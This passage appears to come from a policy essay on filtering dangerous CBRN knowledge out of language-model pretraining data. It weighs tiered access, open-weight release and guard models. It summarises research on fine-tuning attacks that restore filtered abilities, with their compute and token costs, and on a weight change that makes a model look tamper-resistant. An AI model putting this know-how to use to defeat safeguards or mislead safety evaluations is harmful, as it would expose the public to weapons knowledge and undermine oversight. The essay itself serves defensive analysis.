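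Developers have published far more about how they use helpful-only models than about who may use them. In 2025, Anthropic activated its Safety Level 3 measures, which include stronger protection for model weights, with Claude Opus 4. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make CBRN weapons. Anthropic also has an arrangement with trusted partners for Claude Mythos 5, but that model isn't helpful-only. Neither example shows how many employees can use a helpful-only model, whether anyone reviews their prompts, or how long the company keeps the answers. Outsiders need those details to weigh the risk of keeping such a model against its benefits for safety work.

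### Full knowledge for some users

For a company that keeps its weights private, the best argument against filtering is that the knowledge it removes also helps legitimate scientists. A virologist working on a vaccine, for example, needs much of it. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The fully capable model would serve customers as well as safety staff, which makes its cost easier to justify.

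This arrangement has advantages over a single unfiltered model behind a classifier. An ordinary user who gets past the classifier reaches a model that knows little about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability, and that a developer could use this evidence to argue that the model is safe to deploy.

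Controlled access depends on deciding correctly whom to trust, and an attacker could steal a trusted user's account. Each additional user of the private, unfiltered model also makes it less isolated and so harder to defend. Filtering is limited too, because a member of the public can put the missing information in the prompt. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily. A filtered model would still need classifiers, and the people building them would need access to the private model.

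### When anyone can download the weights

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight developers. They can't make users run a classifier in front of a model on their own computers, or recall copies after discovering a problem. Such a developer could publish the filtered version and keep the unfiltered one for safety research, or delete the sensitive modules before release.

O'Brien's filtered models kept their low scores on biological threats after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Many companies adapt open models to their own data with no intention of removing safeguards, and filtering might keep its effect better than circuit breaking when they do.

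Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. The longest attack by O'Brien's team took about 17 hours on two processors, so the need for computing power would deter few attackers. They think the main obstacle would be good training material, which an attacker might need expert help to collect.

Estimates of how much material an attacker needs vary widely. Shilov's filtered models recovered after 85 to 92 million tokens. The largest filtered model that Glarou and Jaggi trained needed only 0.1 million, and even with their added suppression, an attack took 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. The teams used different subjects, filters and measures of recovery, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a developer can't assume its filter will resist attack for as long as O'Brien's did.

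*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions why O'Brien's models were slow to relearn. It describes a way to change how a model's attention layers represent information without changing any of its outputs. The change needed no extra training and made a less filtered model slower to retrain than the strongly filtered one. Slow relearning can therefore depend on how the weights are arranged as well as on what the model never learned. The filter may still have removed the knowledge, but relearning speed isn't a reliable measure of how much it removed.

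If an open-weight developer builds a guard model from its private unfiltered model and releases the weights, someone could fine-tune the guard to write answers again. That could expose the knowledge the developer filtered out of the main model. A very small classifier would reveal less. An online service that returns only scores would keep the weights private, but users would have to send their conversations to the company that runs it.

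Most small developers can't afford a second pretraining run, so they use a guard model that a larger organisation has published. That organisation may have filtered the guard's pretraining data without saying precisely what it removed. A small company that wants to protect a chemistry tutor, for example, may have no way of knowing whether its guard model was trained on the relevant chemistry. It can test the guard on its own harmless questions, but it would need expert help to write dangerous ones.
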